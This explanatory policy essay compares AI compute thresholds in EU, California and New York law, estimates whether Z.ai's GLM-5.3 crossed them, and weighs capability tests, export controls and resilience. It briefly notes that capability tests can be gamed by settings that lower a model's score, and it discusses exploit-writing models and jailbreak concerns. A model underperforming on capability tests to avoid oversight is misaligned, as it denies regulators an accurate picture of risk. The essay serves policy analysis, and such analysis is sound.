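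The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the parameters from theft. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's actual capabilities pose no such risk. The Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists (European Commission, *Article 51*).

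The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

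California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires any developer above the threshold to publish a short report with each new model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was well below that, so it would have been exempt from these extra duties even if GLM-5.3 had passed the computing threshold.

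New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers partly by whether they had spent more than $100 million on training compute. It also had a criterion for distillation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

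The table also includes President Joe Biden's October 2023 order, which required companies to tell the government about their largest models. The order set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a model that writes DNA could be dangerous at a far smaller size than a chatbot.

| Rule | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Other test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
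| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Commission can designate models below it | enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | more duties above $500 million in revenue | in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | more duties above $500 million in revenue | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | none | revoked in January 2025 |

President Donald Trump revoked the order a month before the Arc Institute released Evo 2, which used about 22 times as much compute as the order's threshold for biological models. None of the three current laws has a separate threshold for biological models.

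Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but Congress could override all of these state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override them for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override them and let the federal government block unsafe models.

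### Would GLM-5.3 have passed them?

Z.ai hasn't published the training compute of GLM-5.3, but the 6ND rule gives a rough estimate. *GLM-5* (2026), a paper from Z.ai and Tsinghua University about an earlier model in the same family, reports 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens before post-training. That gives

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (2.85 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about two-thirds of the EU's threshold and one-fifteenth of California's and New York's. Renting the chips would cost about $17 million at the prices used earlier.

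The number of active parameters is fairly safe, since *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also gives 40 billion for GLM-5.3. The number of tokens is less certain, because GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists the training data specific to GLM-5.2 as undisclosed. Z.ai changed how GLM-5.2 searches earlier text and increased the amount it can handle at once to a million tokens (SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*), which must have taken some further training. But the base model would have needed about 13 trillion more tokens than GLM-5 to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. When Z.ai made a similar change to GLM-5, the main adaptation stage took only 20 billion tokens.

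The larger omission is post-training, which produced all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2. California's law counts the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a recital to the EU's law suggests counting fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data. Suppose Z.ai used 1,000 data-centre chips at a quarter of their peak speed for the 59 days between the two models. That would add 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a total of about 8 × 10²⁴, still below the EU's threshold. The total would pass the threshold at about 2,500 chips, and with 10,000 it would be about 2 × 10²⁵, twice the threshold. Passing it would probably take more than 2,500 chips, because chips run less efficiently when a model spends most of its time writing practice attempts, but counting GLM-5.2's own post-training would lower the number needed.

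Whether GLM-5.3 passed the EU's threshold therefore depends on a number only Z.ai knows. It almost certainly didn't pass the American thresholds, since that would have taken about 74,000 chips running for those 59 days.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 also fall below the EU's threshold, while the much weaker Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times the threshold amount of computing power.

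### A cheap filter or a poor proxy?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of these rules. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, so it can put security against theft in place before the model exists. Calculating the number costs almost nothing, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. A developer also can't easily evade the rule, because using less compute with the same methods generally produces a weaker model. And because compute costs money, academics and small start-ups stay below the threshold.

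Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". More compute generally lowers a model's prediction error, a lower error tends to make the model more capable, and a more capable model tends to be more dangerous, but none of these links is reliable. They would therefore use a compute threshold only to decide which models to examine more closely. Tests of those models' abilities would then determine which precautions their developers must take.

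Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute is too weak and unstable a proxy even for that. Better data, post-training and tools can make a model much more capable with little extra training compute, and small models often outperform older, larger ones. Hooker also thought any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

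Later models support much of Hooker's criticism. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the older GPT-4.5 because it could gain more from post-training, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1% to a model's compute and at most about 14% in large models. By that measure, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 used the same amount of compute, but GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many tasks on ExploitGym.

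But a compute threshold that misses GLM-5.3 can still catch the first model with a dangerous ability, because that model will probably come from one of the largest developers. Suppose the ability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If better methods cut the compute needed sixfold each year, a new model could match it with less than 10²⁶ FLOP after about 11 months and with less than 10²⁵ after just over two years. If the cut were threefold each year, reaching those levels would take about one and a half years and three and a half years, respectively. Distillation could make these periods much shorter. Compute thresholds therefore fit the concentration view's plan of supervising a few leading developers, but they miss many of the developers who follow.

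Regulators could lower the threshold each year to keep catching the followers. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have easily caught GLM-5.3, but it would also apply to any company that spends about $2.5 million on chips for one training run. But France and Germany want a higher EU threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi (2025)). In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* predicted that tens of models would pass the current threshold within months (Bertuzzi (2026)). Raising it would save the AI Office from examining many harmless models, but it would leave models like GLM-5.3 even further below the threshold.

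Compute thresholds, like the threshold quantities that left T2's reactor outside both federal rules, measure what is easy to count. They are probably a better guide to danger than the chemical lists were, because more compute generally makes a model more capable, whereas most of the reactive chemicals in the accidents had the lowest hazard rating or none.

The Commission's power to designate smaller models could close much of this gap in the EU, but somebody must first notice the danger. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's parameters two weeks after announcing the model, and a designation after that could impose duties on Z.ai but would not recall any copies. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions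 by 1 January 2027.

### Rules based on what a model can do

A rule could apply to any model that shows dangerous ability in a test, whatever its size. Such a test can be cheap to run but is harder to run well, because a few settings can change the result completely, as the Japanese institute found with GLM-5.3. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation could leave in place settings that lower its model's score. Developers also can't know before training whether the rule will apply to their model.

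The choice of cut-off also matters. If a rule had covered every model that built at least as many exploits as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 would have fallen short of the cut-off by six exploits out of 410 attempts. Regulators would need to set the cut-off well below the level they fear and accept that the rule would also cover some harmless models.

The US government tried a much rougher version of this in June 2026. On 12 June, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers, according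 to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards for releasing the models. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. The administration had also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview for now.

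The letter named two models but set no test for others. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions and cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had worried about jailbreaks. If so, the government acted as much on the weakness of the safeguards as on the models' abilities. An official told Congress that no other agencies formally reviewed the decision (S&P Global, 2026).

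The restrictions also had a doubtful legal basis. Export law traditionally covers goods and technical information that leave the country or reach a foreigner. Users of Mythos 5 receive only its answers, while the parameters stay on Anthropic's machines. Harvard Law Review points out that the Commerce Department itself had said that technology isn't released just because someone could access it.

For 18 days, the order deprived defenders in allied countries of some of the best tools for finding flaws. It had no effect on Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download four days after Lutnick's letter. GLM-5.2 was much weaker than Mythos 5, so the order may have kept some dangerous abilities from attackers for a few weeks. But a government can use such an order only against companies within its reach that keep their models on their own servers. With a clear published test, Anthropic would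 at least have known in advance what it had to fix.

### Controls on chips and parameters

Export controls can also target a model's parameters. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It exempted published parameters, since a licence can't control something anyone can download. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Such a rule could make theft or a secret transfer riskier, but it wouldn't stop a foreign company from training its own model and giving it away.

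Chip controls take effect before a model exists. About 3,600 data-centre chips running at a quarter of their peak speed could do GLM-5.3's estimated initial training in three months. That is less than 4% of the number China could have bought with the $3 billion in apparent smuggling. Chip controls therefore can't reliably prevent a large foreign company from training one such model. They may make such models rarer by leaving fewer chips for experiments and serving customers, which fits Moonshot's forecast of longer gaps between its releases.

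These controls reduce American chipmakers' sales and encourage Chinese companies to use domestic hardware. Z.ai has already adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms. The controls also do little to stop a small group from downloading a finished model and renting a server for a week.

### Preparing for the spread instead of preventing it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should rely mainly on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They think non-proliferation, keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands, is hard to enforce because training gets cheaper and malicious actors won't apply for licences. They also think it could make society more fragile. If most organisations depend on a few closed models, one failure can affect them all, much as one letter in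 June cut off every user of Mythos 5.

They would place most defences closer to the harm. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email provider can see that the message went to thousands of strangers with a suspicious link. For biological weapons, the equivalent would be for DNA companies to check orders more carefully. These defences work whether the attacker used a large model, a small one or none.

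Some evidence from cybersecurity supports building resilience. Experts in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* say companies can find many of their own flaws with cheaper models. AISLE, which combines several models, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, whereas Mythos Preview found one. The article reports that only about a quarter of attacks on companies with fewer than 1,000 employees exploited a software vulnerability. Better control of passwords and access might prevent many of the others. But a PwC consultant told Axios that many medium-sized companies lack the resources to keep up with AI-powered attacks.

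In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that governments should strengthen defences during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in a model and becoming widely available. She argues that trying to prevent the spread indefinitely would take increasingly intrusive surveillance, because models with that ability would need less and less computing power.

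The buffer for exploit-writing lasted less than five months, from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's parameters. Slowing a capability's spread can lengthen the buffer, so non-proliferation and resilience partly complement each other. Protecting parameters from theft or making distillation harder could give defenders a few more months at modest cost, even if neither can contain a capability permanently.

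The main objection to relying on resilience is that governments can't defend against some harms in time, however well they use the buffer. In the COVID-19 pandemic, about 11 months passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 and the first authorisations of fully tested vaccines in Western countries. That was exceptionally fast, but still longer than the three to eight months by which downloadable models trail closed ones. Scientists also can't start developing a vaccine for a pathogen that nobody has designed yet.

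This objection is strong for contagious pathogens but much weaker for most software flaws, which a vendor can repair once it knows about them. The objection gives governments a good reason to want non-proliferation to work for biology, but it doesn't make non-proliferation feasible. A compute threshold high enough to exempt most start-ups would miss a model like Evo 2, and fine-tuning can partly restore knowledge that developers leave out.

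Some biological defences don't depend on knowing the pathogen. Governments can stockpile good masks, monitor sewage for unfamiliar viruses, improve the air in public buildings and require checks on DNA orders. Most of this would take years, so governments would have to begin well before any developer has a model that makes these defences urgent.
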